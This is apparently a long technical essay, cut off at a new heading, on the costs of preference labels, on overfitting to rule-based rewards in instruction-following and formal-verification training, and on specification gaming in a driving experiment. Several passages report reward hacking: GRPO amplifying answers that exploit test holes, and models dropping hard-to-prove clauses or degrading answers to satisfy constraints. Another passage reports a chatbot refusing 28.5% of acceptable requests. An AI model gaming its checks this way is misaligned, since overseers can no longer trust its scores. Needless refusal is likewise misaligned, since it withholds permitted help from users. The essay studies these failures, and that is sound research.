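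In *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training, Lambert estimates that a preference label costs $1 to more than $10 from a human and less than $0.01 from a language model. Experts can cost more. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* took a median of 1.92 minutes to compare two pieces of legal work. Yang, Chen and colleagues value lawyers' time at $125 an hour for those from a data company and $1,000 for those at large firms, so a comparison costs about $4 or $32. Scoring one piece against a rubric took 4.73 minutes, or about $10 at the lower rate, so in this case written requirements would save money only if a machine checked them. In medicine, *Metric Match* (2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists.

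Crowd workers charge less, but some of their work is unusable. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), researchers paid 41 crowd workers to decide whether "they" was singular or plural in examples. Discarding the work of 23 raised the price of a usable label from $0.41 to $0.93. The hate-speech labels cost only $0.083 each from a crowd worker and $0.001 from GPT-5.2. According to the blogger jmamath in *The Economics of Alignment*, Lee and colleagues estimated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) that a human comparison cost $0.67, a figure now only of historical interest.

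LLM graders are not always cheap. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates at most $0.0025 per example for a model that researchers host themselves, but about $0.36 for GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model. Three crowd workers together cost £0.41 per example in the same study.

Suppose a legal team spends 80 hours at $125 an hour on writing and testing specifications, so that $F$ is $10,000. The 80 hours are an assumption, since the experiments in this field rarely report how long this work takes. With $4 for a lawyer's comparison and $0.01 for an automatic one, the break-even point is

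$$n^* = \frac{10{,}000}{4.00 - 0.01} \approx 2{,}500$$

Other prices give very different results for the same fixed cost:

| Human label | Automatic label | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|
| $10 (upper part of Lambert's range) | $0.01 | 1,000 labels |
| $4 (lawyer's comparison) | $0.01 | 2,500 labels |
| $1 (bottom of Lambert's range) | $0.01 | 10,100 labels |
| $0.93 (usable crowd label) | $0.36 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 17,500 labels |
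| $0.083 (crowd label for hate speech) | $0.001 | 122,000 labels |

The price of the automatic label hardly matters below about one cent. If the label were free, the lawyers' break-even point would fall by only six labels.

In the driving experiment, 3,000 human comparisons at $4 each would have cost $12,000, as much as 96 hours of expert work at $125 an hour. At $1 each, they would have cost as much as 24 hours. If preparing the 15 formulas, the world models and the conversion software took longer than that, human labels would have been cheaper for this one training run. A second run could reuse the formulas and the world models, so it would cost very little.

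### Fixed costs that recur

The formula assumes that developers pay $F$ only once. That is true of traffic rules, which apply to every driving task, but an answer key covers a single prompt. The blogger ddkang points out in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models needs verifiable answers as well as good data, and that post-training often requires experts. Rubrics can also be specific to one task. If a lawyer takes an hour to write such a rubric, it costs as much as 31 comparisons at the same hourly rate, and few developers would buy that many for one prompt.

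Human labels also help score more answers than the formula suggests, because a reward model trained on them can score any number of new answers for the cost of running the model. In reinforcement learning, both methods therefore score each new answer automatically. They differ mainly in their fixed costs, since one needs comparisons to train the reward model and the other needs specifications.

The comparisons lose value over time, though. Lambert explains that preference data works best when the answers come from a recent version of the model being trained, and mentions that Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. Traffic rules can still be used to check outputs after the model improves.

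### Measured costs

The safety experiment by Mu and colleagues gives the clearest comparison of how many labels each method needs. Annotators rated four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts for the human baseline, or some 26,800 answers. Researchers labelled 518 answers by hand to tune the prompts for the rule-based grader, about one fiftieth as many. The difference in labour was smaller, because they had to judge up to 21 propositions separately for each answer, which could mean as many as 10,900 yes/no decisions.

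The rest of the preparation was mostly automatic. Fitting the weights took a couple of minutes on a standard laptop, and about 300 prompts per category would have been enough.

Mu and colleagues also trained the smaller chatbot on only 518 human-labelled answers. It refused 28.5% of acceptable requests, compared with 6.3% for the rule-based version. They treat this as a rough estimate because different people labelled the two sets.

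The saving looks much smaller as a share of the whole project. The rules replaced only the human safety data, which made up about 1% of the reward model's training data and 3% of the supervised fine-tuning data.

The rules also added a running cost, for which the paper gives no figure. Each answer requires 13 to 18 separate queries to a grader about the size of GPT-4, one for each proposition relevant to that type of response. A smaller grader would be cheaper but much less reliable. One trained with about 0.5% as much computing power agreed with the hand-made labels 74.8% of the time, compared with 93.6% for the large one.

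Repeated grading can easily cost more than the training itself. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, a 72-billion-parameter model graded pairs of answers to 130,000 instructions on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 processors. The time depended on how many grades the team averaged for each checklist item:

| Grades per item | Hours of grading | Processor-hours |
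|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 256 |
| 5 | 40 | 320 |
| 10 | 72 | 576 |
| 25 | 92 | 736 |

DPO training on the results took about three hours on the same kind of machine, so grading took roughly 11 to 31 times as long. Using five grades per item kept much of the benefit in less than half the time, but the gains on FollowBench became less consistent with fewer than 25 grades per item. These hours do not include writing the checklists.

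Viswanathan and colleagues warn that many practitioners could not afford the full version. It is still cheap compared with human labels. The team kept about 52,000 pairs, or 40% of the total. Renting an H100 costs a few dollars an hour, or a few cents for each pair kept. The rental price would have to reach about $71 an hour for each of these pairs to cost $1.

Nearly all the work in using short scripts is writing them. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 constraints for training and 58 for testing, each with its own Python function. They collected ideas from people who use language models, dropped any constraint that was hard to check with a script, and listed the ones that contradict each other. People also checked that the constraint in every test prompt suited the task. Most of the experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 training prompts, built from the 29 training constraints and 25 constraint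 types from IFEval. Training took about a day on eight GPUs, and running the scripts must have taken a tiny share of that time.

### Why model checking can become expensive

With a model checker, the price of another label depends on the size of the world model. The ten propositions in the driving experiment allow $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ states before pruning. Each further proposition doubles the number of states and quadruples the number of possible transitions:

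| Propositions | Candidate states | Possible transitions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 million |
| 13 | 8,192 | 67 million |
| 20 | 1 million | 1.1 trillion |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 1.2 quintillion |

Three propositions for cyclists (on the left, on the right and ahead) would be enough to move from the first row to the second. Forming the product automaton multiplies the number of states again, by six for the first right-turn controller.

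Pruning transitions between states makes the check faster, but someone has to decide which ones to prune. Going through every ordered pair of states takes 25 decisions for the five states at a traffic light and more than a million for 1,024 states, which is too many for a person to make one by one. Modelling each kind of junction separately avoids most of this work. Allowing every transition avoids all of it but makes the check much slower.

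These counts make small models look harder to check than they are. NuSMV can represent large sets of states with compact formulas instead of listing each state, and 1,024 states is a small number for it. However, this representation works better for some systems than for others, and in the worst case the checking time also grows exponentially with the length of the LTL formula.

Yang and colleagues do not report how long their checks took. Their 3,000 pairs contain at most 6,000 different answers, so checking each answer against all 15 formulas took at most 90,000 checks. A simulator avoids the growth in the number of states, but each controller needs several runs, and detecting rare events may take many more.

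### When the policy changes

When a company that uses human labels revises its policy, it may have to discard old labels and pay for new ones. It also has to explain the new instruction to annotators and audit samples of their work every week. Mu and colleagues use rules instead. They edit the description of a proposition, run the grader on the 518 labelled answers, read its mistakes, and repeat this a few times. The correction then applies to every answer that the chatbot writes in training.

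Collecting new labels is slow. Lambert describes a fairly small contract for preference data as costing about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. At $1 to $10 per label, that would buy 50,000 to 500,000 labels. Buyers expect to throw out more of the early batches for poor quality. They also have to book annotators weeks ahead for fields in high demand, such as mathematics and coding.

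Human data can sometimes be repaired without new ratings. When the first chatbot trained on human labels refused every acceptable request, Mu and colleagues corrected the training data with refusals from a handwritten list of about 50. Developers can also keep old labels and add rules. In another experiment, the team added its rules to a reward model trained on outdated safety data, and the resulting chatbot was safer and had a rate of needless refusals about ten percentage points lower.

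For a model checker, the cost of a change depends on whether the new rule fits the existing vocabulary. Suppose a city bans right turns on red:

$$\Box(\neg\text{green traffic light} \rightarrow \neg\text{turn right})$$

This formula uses only existing propositions and actions, so NuSMV can check it against every stored controller straight away. A rule about cyclists would need new propositions and new world models. The language model would also have to restate every answer in the larger vocabulary, and NuSMV would have to check all the new controllers.

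Even an easy change may require new answers. Both right-turn controllers from the driving experiment break the ban. The first checks the light early and can still turn after it has gone red, while the second never waits for green. The second would still rank higher, so DPO would keep training the model to prefer an answer that now breaks the law. Rescoring old answers can teach the new rule only if some of them obey it. With either kind of label, developers also have to retrain the model.

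### "Unlimited" data

According to Yang and colleagues, automatic ranking can supply "an unlimited number of data points". Each additional pair takes only computing time. However, the formulas, the world model and the conversion rules already determine which of any two answers ranks higher. More pairs can help the model apply the 15 requirements to new tasks and new wording, but they would not teach it to look out for cyclists, because the specifications never mention them.

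Useful pairs also become rarer as training succeeds, because answers that satisfy all 15 formulas tie. Developers then need harder tasks or more rules.

A human label can reflect a requirement that nobody wrote down. For example, a driving instructor might mark down an answer that doesn't mention the mirrors. But many human labels only help to average out disagreement. In *JudgmentBench*, lawyers agreed with the majority of their colleagues only 66.2% of the time on which quality level was better, although they usually saw different versions of the work. A deterministic verifier would give the same pair the same label every time, so a second label would add nothing.

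A dataset built from scripted constraints can grow large without any new requirements. Pyatkin and colleagues had 54 constraint types for training, which can form about 3.5 million combinations of up to five, including contradictory ones. These combinations all draw on the same 54 requirements, and adding a 55th means writing another script.

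## Does the model overfit to the specifications it was trained on?

Yang and colleagues expect their driving model to overfit to some degree, and they defend this. They designed the method for a single domain, and within that domain, they argue, some overfitting "provides stronger guarantees" that outputs satisfy the critical specifications. Whether the defence works depends on what the word means, because it covers three separate failures:

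| Failure | Driving example | Test that detects it |
|---|---|---|
| The model complies on training prompts but not on new ones | It describes a safe right turn but not a safe way through a roundabout | New prompts, same specifications |
| The model satisfies the specifications used in training but not others | It obeys the 15 traffic rules but breaks a new rule about cyclists | Held-out specifications |
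| The model loses abilities that no specification measures | Its instructions become too terse for a person to follow | Tests unrelated to the specifications |

### Does overfitting give stronger guarantees?

The driving experiment gives good evidence that the model did not overfit to its training tasks, since compliance also rose on the validation tasks. It could not have detected overfitting to the specifications, because none were held out from training.

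Researchers could fix this with a small change, by ranking the answers on 14 formulas and counting how often the trained model's controllers satisfy the fifteenth. For a fair test, the held-out formula would need to cover a case that no other formula covers, such as $\Phi_{14}$, which forbids driving straight on while a pedestrian is ahead. Holding out $\Phi_{11}$ would show nothing, because $\Phi_5$ already covers it.

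The group's 2025 paper on improving prompts comes closest to testing this. The model trained with DPO-AF complied less often on robots not included in its training, but new robots have different tasks as well as different rules, so the drop may have several causes.

The claim about guarantees is mistaken because the guarantees come from verification, not training. The theorem that extends a model checker's result to the real system applies to any controller, however it was produced. A verified answer from the original Llama-2 is therefore as safe as one from the fine-tuned version, and an unchecked answer from either has no guarantee.

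Training makes compliant answers more common. If a share $p$ of a model's answers satisfies every rule, it takes $1/p$ attempts on average to get one that does. Raising $p$ from 20% to 80% would cut the average from 5 attempts to 1.25. This time saving is a good reason to specialise a model, but safety still comes from checking each answer against the rules.

One example in the appendix suggests that specialisation can remove a useful precaution. Before fine-tuning, the model's answer for a left turn was to wait for the left-turn light to go green, wait for oncoming traffic to clear, and then turn. This broke $\Phi_{12}$, which forbids turning left without a green left-turn light while another car is coming, probably because the light can change during the second wait. After fine-tuning, the answer was to stop if the light is not green and turn if it is. That answer passes all 15 formulas,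 but it no longer includes the wait for oncoming traffic. No formula requires that wait while the left-turn light is green, so the ranking did not reward keeping it. A careful driver would still check for oncoming traffic, because other drivers sometimes run red lights.

### A benchmark of held-out specifications

Pyatkin and colleagues tested for all three failures in one study. They started with IFEval, the benchmark with 25 types of checkable instruction. By 2025 even some models with two billion parameters scored above 80% on it, and the researchers suspected that developers had taught their models those 25 types instead of how to follow instructions in general.

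They therefore wrote new types of constraint, 58 for IFBench and 29 for a training set called IFTrain. Some IFBench constraints are ordinary, such as a range for the word count, while others are deliberately awkward, such as using only words whose length is a prime number or writing two statements for every question. Most of the 300 test prompts combine such constraints with requests from real chatbot conversations that had not been publicly released. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time, scored below 50%, which confirmed the suspicion.

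The researchers then trained the eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with GRPO, starting from a version that had already undergone ordinary DPO. The training prompts used constraint types from both IFTrain and IFEval. IFEval therefore tested the model on new prompts with familiar constraint types, and IFBench tested it on held-out types.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
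| IFEval | Constraint types used in training | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | Held-out constraint types | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Open-ended requests | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU | Knowledge | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Reasoning | 68.7 | 68.9 |

(The IFBench score is well above the 30.6% from the same team's comparison of DPO with GRPO, which used only 31,751 prompts.)

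The model clearly learned more than its training prompts. Whether it learned more than its training constraints depends on how one measures improvement. Its score rose by 19.1 points on IFBench and 11.1 on IFEval, but IFBench left far more room for improvement. Training removed 59% of the model's failures on IFEval and only 26% on IFBench, so a good part of the skill transferred, though less than half.

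The third failure also occurred, though only in one area. Scores for mathematics, knowledge and reasoning barely changed, but the win rate on AlpacaEval fell by more than a third. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 rate how well each answer handled the request, without considering the constraint, and it rated the answers from before training higher. The trained model tended to put the constraint ahead of the request.

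"Held-out" is a looser term here than it sounds, because the training and test lists in the paper's appendices have close neighbours. One constraint, to use a given keyword as a particular word of a particular sentence, is in both lists. Other pairs differ only in detail:

- The training set asks for one palindrome, and IFBench asks for ten.
- The training set forbids repeating any word, and IFBench limits how often a word may repeat.
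- The training set asks for a response that starts and ends with the same word, and IFBench asks for the same in each paragraph.

This could explain some of the transfer. The gains varied widely between categories of IFBench constraint:

| IFBench category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 7.0 | 48.1 |
| Format | 35.2 | 64.3 |
| Sentences | 13.3 | 36.7 |
| Counting | 45.3 | 53.1 |

The largest gain was in the words category, where at least five of the 13 constraints have a close counterpart in the training set. A score for the other eight would measure transfer better, but the published results are broken down only by category.

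### Which training data reduce overfitting?

Variety in the training prompts helped most consistently. Pyatkin and colleagues varied the maximum number of constraints per training prompt from one to six. A maximum of five or six gave better results on both IFEval and IFBench than a maximum of three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts have at most two. A likely reason is that a model cannot satisfy six constraints at once by using a separate trick for each.

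Another experiment kept all 29 IFTrain types and added 5, 10, 15, 20 or all 25 of the IFEval types. The IFEval score was highest with all 25. The IFBench score changed much less, although it still improved with a larger and more varied set. Training on the types in a test therefore mainly improves the score on that test.

Models can even overfit to the numbers in a constraint. One model was trained on "at most N sentences" with N between 20 and 40, while the test used values from 1 to 20. Models trained on separate ranges like these consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the test's range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the exact range, and often better. Widening the range is easy because it only requires changing the limits in the program that writes the prompts.

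The researchers also left out one category of constraint at a time. Removing length or keyword constraints lowered the IFEval score most, while removing letter-case or format constraints hardly mattered. Before this training, the model already scored 82.9% on case and 94.2% on format, compared with 79.3% on keywords and 68.6% on length. It had less room to improve on case and format, so the small drops may not mean that those skills transfer from other constraints. The tests of ranges and categories also used only IFEval, so they measure transfer only among familiar kinds of constraint.

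The form of the conversation matters too. In some training prompts, the constraint came in a later message that asked the model to rewrite an earlier answer. The table shows how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did on IFBench after different training:

| Training conversations | Constraint in the first message | Constraint in a later message |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint in the first message | 45.9 | 71.7 |
| Constraint in a later message | 34.7 | 68.6 |
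| Both kinds | 54.8 | 72.9 |

Training only on rewriting transferred poorly to ordinary prompts, where the untrained model had scored 31.3. Training on a mix of rewriting and ordinary prompts gave the best results on both.

Reasoning before answering may help as well. The researchers also trained base models, which had only gone through pre-training, and prompted them to reason first. Llama 3.1 reached 54.1% on IFBench and Qwen2.5 reached 53.7%, compared with 44.6% and 45.9% for the versions that started from post-trained models. On IFEval, the versions that started from post-trained models scored one to four points higher. The base models could also write up to 10,240 tokens instead of 2,048, which leaves room to count words and check a draft, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of reasoning. After this training, the Qwen2.5 base model scored only 1.1 on AlpacaEval, so it is not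 a usable chatbot.

For the driving rules, these results suggest adding new kinds of rule before adding more pairs. Fifteen overlapping formulas offer little variety.

### IFBench scores in 2026

The best models now score far above the 50% of early 2025:

| Model | IFBench |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 (Medium) | 83.3 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 78.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9 |
| InfiX-V1-preview | 73.7 |
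| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 73.6 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 59.9 |
| Leading Claude models, May 2026 | 54.3–58.6 |

The top two scores come from Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, a running leaderboard. Ai2 (2026), which created IFBench, reported the figures for Gemini, GPT and Claude before OpenAI and Anthropic released newer models. The other three scores come from *InfiX-V1* (2026), a November report on an open model, and may reflect slightly different test settings.

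Following held-out constraints appears to be a separate skill from general ability. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the same score on Artificial Analysis's overall index, but Gemini was at least 18 points ahead on IFBench. GLM-5.3 Flash is within about a point of DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, but 14 points behind it on IFBench. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that precise instruction following rarely improves as a by-product of training on code or tool use. IFBench still separates the leading models, while most benchmarks in the company's index stop doing so within about six months.

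The gap between IFEval and IFBench scores remains wide for small models trained on constraints. *STAIF* (2026) reports that a version of Tülu 3 averaged 92.0% on IFEval and 52.7% on IFBench. This gap of 39 points is smaller than the 48 points in the 2025 experiment, but the two gaps are not strictly comparable because the *STAIF* averages include lenient scores and scores for single constraints.

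Public benchmarks also stop being held out. IFEval's 25 constraint types are now commonly used for training. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), for example, uses a public training set of 56,339 prompts whose constraints all come from those types. The IFBench constraints and their scripts are public too, and at least one research team has included IFBench-style constraints in a training mixture. A score of 83% in 2026 can therefore mean that a model follows unfamiliar instructions well, or that it was trained on very similar ones.

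### Abilities that no script measures

AlpacaEval scores fell for more than one model. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) trained five models on the constraint data that Pyatkin and colleagues released. These were two sizes of Qwen3, each with and without step-by-step reasoning, and the same Tülu 3 model as before. The reward was the share of constraints satisfied.

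Average compliance on IFBench rose from 27.0% to 44.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol also rated each answer from 1 to 10 on how well it dealt with the request alone. The average rating fell from 4.5 to 3.0, and ratings fell for all five models.

Some loss of quality is unavoidable, since a summary in which every word starts with the next letter of the alphabet will be poor. But the rating also fell by 1.26 points on prompts whose constraints the model satisfied both before and after training, compared with 2.05 points on prompts where training turned a failure into a pass.

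Three other benchmarks grade answers against lists of criteria that cover both the constraints and the content. They give nine measures for each of the five models, and training improved only 14 of the resulting 45 scores over the starting models. The larger Qwen3 model with reasoning improved on six of its nine measures, and the smaller one without reasoning improved on none. One of the benchmarks, ComplexBench, scores different kinds of requirement separately. Format, the kind closest to the training constraints, improved for four of the five models, but the scores for wording, meaning and usefulness fell for all five.

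The KL penalty, the usual defence against such losses, did not solve the problem. The table gives results for the smaller Qwen3 model without reasoning:

| Training | IFBench | Quality of answers (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 3.98 |
| Verifier reward | 41.4 | 2.16 |
| Verifier reward with a penalty 50 times as strong | 23.0 | 3.98 |
| CALIF | 28.8 | 4.01 |

A penalty strong enough to preserve quality also prevented nearly all of the learning.

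CALIF (calibrated likelihood for instruction following) is the method that Yoon and colleagues propose instead. They start from Bayes' rule for an answer $y$, given a request $x$ and constraints $c$:

$$p(y \mid x, c) \;\propto\; p(c \mid x, y)\; p(y \mid x)$$

A verifier measures the first factor, the probability that the answer meets the constraints. Its reward leaves out the second factor, which is how plausible the answer is as a reply to the request alone. A string of required keywords scores perfectly on the first factor and very badly on the second.

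Rewarding plausibility directly causes a new problem, because repetitive text is easy to predict. A model trained that way wrote answers more than three times as long as before, full of repeated phrases, with an average quality of 1.9. CALIF therefore rewards plausibility only within limits. Let $\ell$ be the average log-probability per token that the starting model gives the answer when it sees only the request. For each prompt, the starting model writes one answer with the constraints in view, which sets the lower limit $\ell_0$, and one without them, which sets the upper limit $\ell_1$. If $v$ is the share of constraints satisfied, the reward is

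$$r = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ v + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } v > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

An answer inside the limits that satisfies no constraint earns nothing.

Across the five models, CALIF kept the average quality at 4.6 and improved 40 of the 45 measures. But compliance on IFBench rose by only 7.7 points, compared with 18.0 points with the verifier reward alone. Much of that larger gain apparently came at the expense of answer quality.

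Full-scale training shows a similar pattern. OLMo 3 is a family of open models whose developers released versions from before and after RLVR, which covered several tasks besides constraints. In all three pairs that Yoon and colleagues compared, the later version complied more often but gave worse answers. Among leading models, too, those with higher IFBench scores tended to give lower-quality answers to the IFBench prompts, according to three LLM graders, a difference in quality that the leaderboard figures do not reflect.

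### When the reward also covers content

The losses so far followed training on constraints that a script can check. In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) combined scripts with an LLM grader and found much better transfer. Their 22,000 training instructions have about six constraints each, of five types. Scripts check length, keywords and format, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, judges content and style. The reward is the average of two scores, one for the scripted constraints and one for the judged ones. Each score is 1 if the response meets all the constraints in that group and 0 otherwise.

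Training raised the strict IFEval score of an earlier version of Tülu 3, which had only gone through supervised fine-tuning, from 68.4% to 84.5%. Most IFEval categories improved, including some outside the five types used in training, although those five types gained more. One of the few exceptions, answering in a given language, was already at 100%. The model also became better at following instructions from a system prompt (33.2% to 54.7%) and in the third turn of multilingual conversations (40.3% to 54.0%), although all the training data were single-turn and in English.

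The model also kept its ability to chat. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 7.9 to 22.0, and its school mathematics score rose from 78.8% to 83.4%. The contrast with the earlier results is partly due to the low starting AlpacaEval score, which left a lot of room for improvement. The finished Tülu 3 model, which went through DPO and RLVR, reached 39.9. On a second model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, AlpacaEval fell slightly, from 16.6 to 15.5.

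Peng and colleagues then removed parts of the reward:

| Reward | IFEval | Conversations, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| Scripts and LLM grader | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| LLM grader for all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| LLM grader for content and style only | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Scripts for length, keywords and format only | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |

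CFBench covers a wide range of constraints, with prompts in Chinese. The model trained with scripts alone clearly overfit to its specifications. It did better than the untrained model on IFEval but worse on CFBench, which tests requirements that the reward had left out.

The row for content and style shows the opposite. That model received no reward for meeting length, keyword or format constraints, yet it improved by almost eight points on IFEval, where scripts check every constraint. It scored slightly higher there than the model trained with scripts. The comparison is uneven because about 78% of the training constraints concerned content or style, so scripts provided a much smaller part of the signal. Still, training on broad requirements seems to carry over to narrow ones more easily than the reverse.

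A newer experiment is less encouraging about transfer. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, built tasks in which a model drafts a document from an outline, with separate constraints for each section. One section might have to be in German, use the word "tournament" three times and describe the origins of a championship. An LLM grader checks the content, so a document that only meets the formal constraints scores close to zero. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on these tasks (LIFT-Train) and, for comparison, on IFTrain:

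| Benchmark | Before | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

The most independent tests are AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, whose requirements were written by people. Training on IFTrain lowered both scores slightly and training on LIFT-Train raised both slightly, but changes of less than two points could easily be noise. Answer length gives clearer evidence of damage. On new prompts, the median answer of the model trained on IFTrain shrank from 114 words to 28.5, and to 18 with longer training. Training on LIFT-Train did not have this effect.

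Checking the content therefore protected the model's answers but did not teach the model a general skill. LIFT-Train added 40 points on its own benchmark but about one point or less on each of the other benchmarks.

Goldstein and colleagues also tested transfer between more similar tasks. They trained Qwen3-32B only on documents with sections, then tested it on tasks without an outline, where every constraint applies to the whole text. Its score rose from 0.604 to 0.805, compared with 0.896 for training on both kinds, so about 69% of the possible gain carried over. When they trained on tasks without an outline and tested on documents with sections, about 47% carried over. A third to a half of the gain was therefore lost, even though the types of constraint were largely the same and only their arrangement changed.

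### New programs, same verifier

Scripts and LLM graders make mistakes that a model can learn to exploit. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, allows a much stricter test. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that the verifier tries to prove that code does what its annotations state. These annotations form a contract that states what the inputs must satisfy and what the program then ensures about its output. Dafny users call the annotations specifications, but in this study the model writes them.

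In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models to write contracts for existing code. They used 3,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning and 4,500 for GRPO, with rewards from the Dafny verifier. To test the models outside their training domain, they built DafnyComp, in which each program chains several functions from programming exercises, whereas the training programs usually had one or two functions.

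On 300 of these programs, the verifier accepted 14.0% of the contracts from the largest model (14 billion parameters) after GRPO, up from 8.3% before. It accepted 2.7% of those from Claude, which had written the training contracts. The gain from GRPO is 17 programs, which is probably more than chance. On programs like those in training, GRPO also raised the share that the model solved at least once in 128 attempts, so it did more than make the model consistent at what it could already do.

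This is good evidence that training with a verifier transfers to new and harder prompts. It does not test held-out specifications, because the requirement that the verifier be able to prove the contract stayed the same throughout.

A second measure in the study comes closer to one. A contract can be provable and nearly worthless, for instance if it promises only that a sorting function returns a list of the same length. Yan and colleagues therefore also checked whether each contract was at least as strong as a reference contract. Write $P$ and $Q$ for the model's conditions on the input and the output, and $P^*$ and $Q^*$ for those of the reference. The verifier has to prove two statements:

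$$P^* \Rightarrow P \qquad\text{and}\qquad P^* \Rightarrow (Q \Rightarrow Q^*)$$

The contract must accept every input that the reference accepts, and for those inputs it must promise at least as much.

When the reward covered only correct syntax and provability, the share of provable contracts rose and the share of strong ones kept falling. The model left out clauses that were hard to prove. So even with a sound verifier, the model got worse at a requirement the reward did not cover. Adding strength to the reward stopped the decline and only slightly reduced provability, but it required a reference contract for every training program.

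## Can a model meet every specification and still behave badly?

A model can meet every specification and still behave badly if the specifications omit something that matters, such as a rule about pedestrians on the left. A model may also pass verification and behave badly because the world model describes the road wrongly, the translation of an answer into a controller changes its meaning, or the verifier accepts an output that breaks the specification. Specification gaming occurs when an output satisfies the letter of a specification but defeats its purpose. Researchers often call it reward hacking when training makes such outputs more common, so that the reward rises while performance on the intended task falls.

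A model can meet every specification and still behave badly without intending to cheat. Suppose it samples eight answers to a coding task. Two solve the task, one exploits a hole in the tests, and only these three pass. GRPO gives each of them the same advantage of about 1.29 because, as Gupta and Joshi point out, the algorithm amplifies whatever the verifier accepts. If the model finds the hole more easily than the solution, answers that exploit it will take up a growing share of later samples. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes how the average reward can then keep rising while the model gets worse at the task.

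The driving experiment by Yang and colleagues contains two examples of missing rules, neither of which they discuss. Both come from applying their 15 printed formulas by hand.

### A car that never moves

Suppose a controller stops at every moment, whatever the task.

| What the formulas require | Formulas | Result for a car that always stops |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at some point, or always take one of the four actions | $\Phi_1$, $\Phi_4$, $\Phi_6$, $\Phi_8$ | Satisfied |
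| Do not turn or go straight under certain conditions | $\Phi_2$, $\Phi_3$, $\Phi_5$, $\Phi_9$, $\Phi_{11}$, $\Phi_{12}$, $\Phi_{14}$, $\Phi_{15}$ | Satisfied |
| Do something other than stop at some point | $\Phi_7$, $\Phi_{10}$, $\Phi_{13}$ | Can fail |

The parked car satisfies at least 12 of the 15 formulas, or 80%. The untuned Llama-2 averaged about 60%, so the ranking would put the parked car above a typical answer from that model.

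The parked car does even better at some junctions. $\Phi_7$ and $\Phi_{10}$ can fail only where a light turns green, and $\Phi_{13}$ only at a stop sign. The car therefore scores 13 at a traffic light without a stop sign, and 14 at a stop sign without a light. At a roundabout with neither, if NuSMV uses the world model for that junction alone, the car scores 15 and no answer could outrank it.

The parked car passes these formulas vacuously, which means that some part of each formula makes no difference to the result. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, give the example "every request is eventually followed by an acknowledgment", which holds in any system that never receives a request. The basic test replaces one part of the formula with "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy, and runs the model checker again. If the formula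 still holds, that part was irrelevant. For example, $\Phi_5$ forbids turning right when a car is coming from the left or a pedestrian is on the right. Replacing that condition with "true" gives:

$$\Box\,\neg\text{turn right}$$

The parked car also satisfies this, so its pass on $\Phi_5$ is vacuous. The same test shows that all 12 of its guaranteed passes are vacuous.

This problem is old in hardware design. Gurfinkel and Chechik cite IBM researchers who found in 1997 that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new design. Those passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the description of the environment. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), commercial model checkers now routinely test for vacuity, but the test suites and commands that check the work of AI agents have no equivalent.

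DPO-AF gives full credit for a vacuous pass. Removing that credit would penalize good controllers too, because they also pass some formulas vacuously. For example, the fine-tuned right-turn controller never turns left or goes straight. If it also never meets a stop sign at a traffic light, it vacuously passes at least seven formulas that are irrelevant to its task. A vacuous pass on $\Phi_5$ would be a much better warning, because it would mean that a right-turn controller never turns right.

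The direct repair is to require the manoeuvre. The sample code in the appendix includes such a formula for left turns, although it is not among the 15:

$$\Box\Diamond\,\text{turn left}$$

This would fail the parked car, but it would also fail a controller that follows the rules if the light stayed red forever, which the code allows. A fairer version is $\Diamond\,\text{green left-turn light} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{turn left}$, which requires the car to turn left at some point only if the left-turn light is green at some point. This formula covers only one kind of task, so each manoeuvre would need its own.

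There is no sign that Llama-2 learned to satisfy the specifications by staying stopped. Both fine-tuned answers in the paper make the turn. DPO can only reward sampled answers, and a model asked to list the steps for a right turn is unlikely to write only "stop".

### A left turn without a check for traffic

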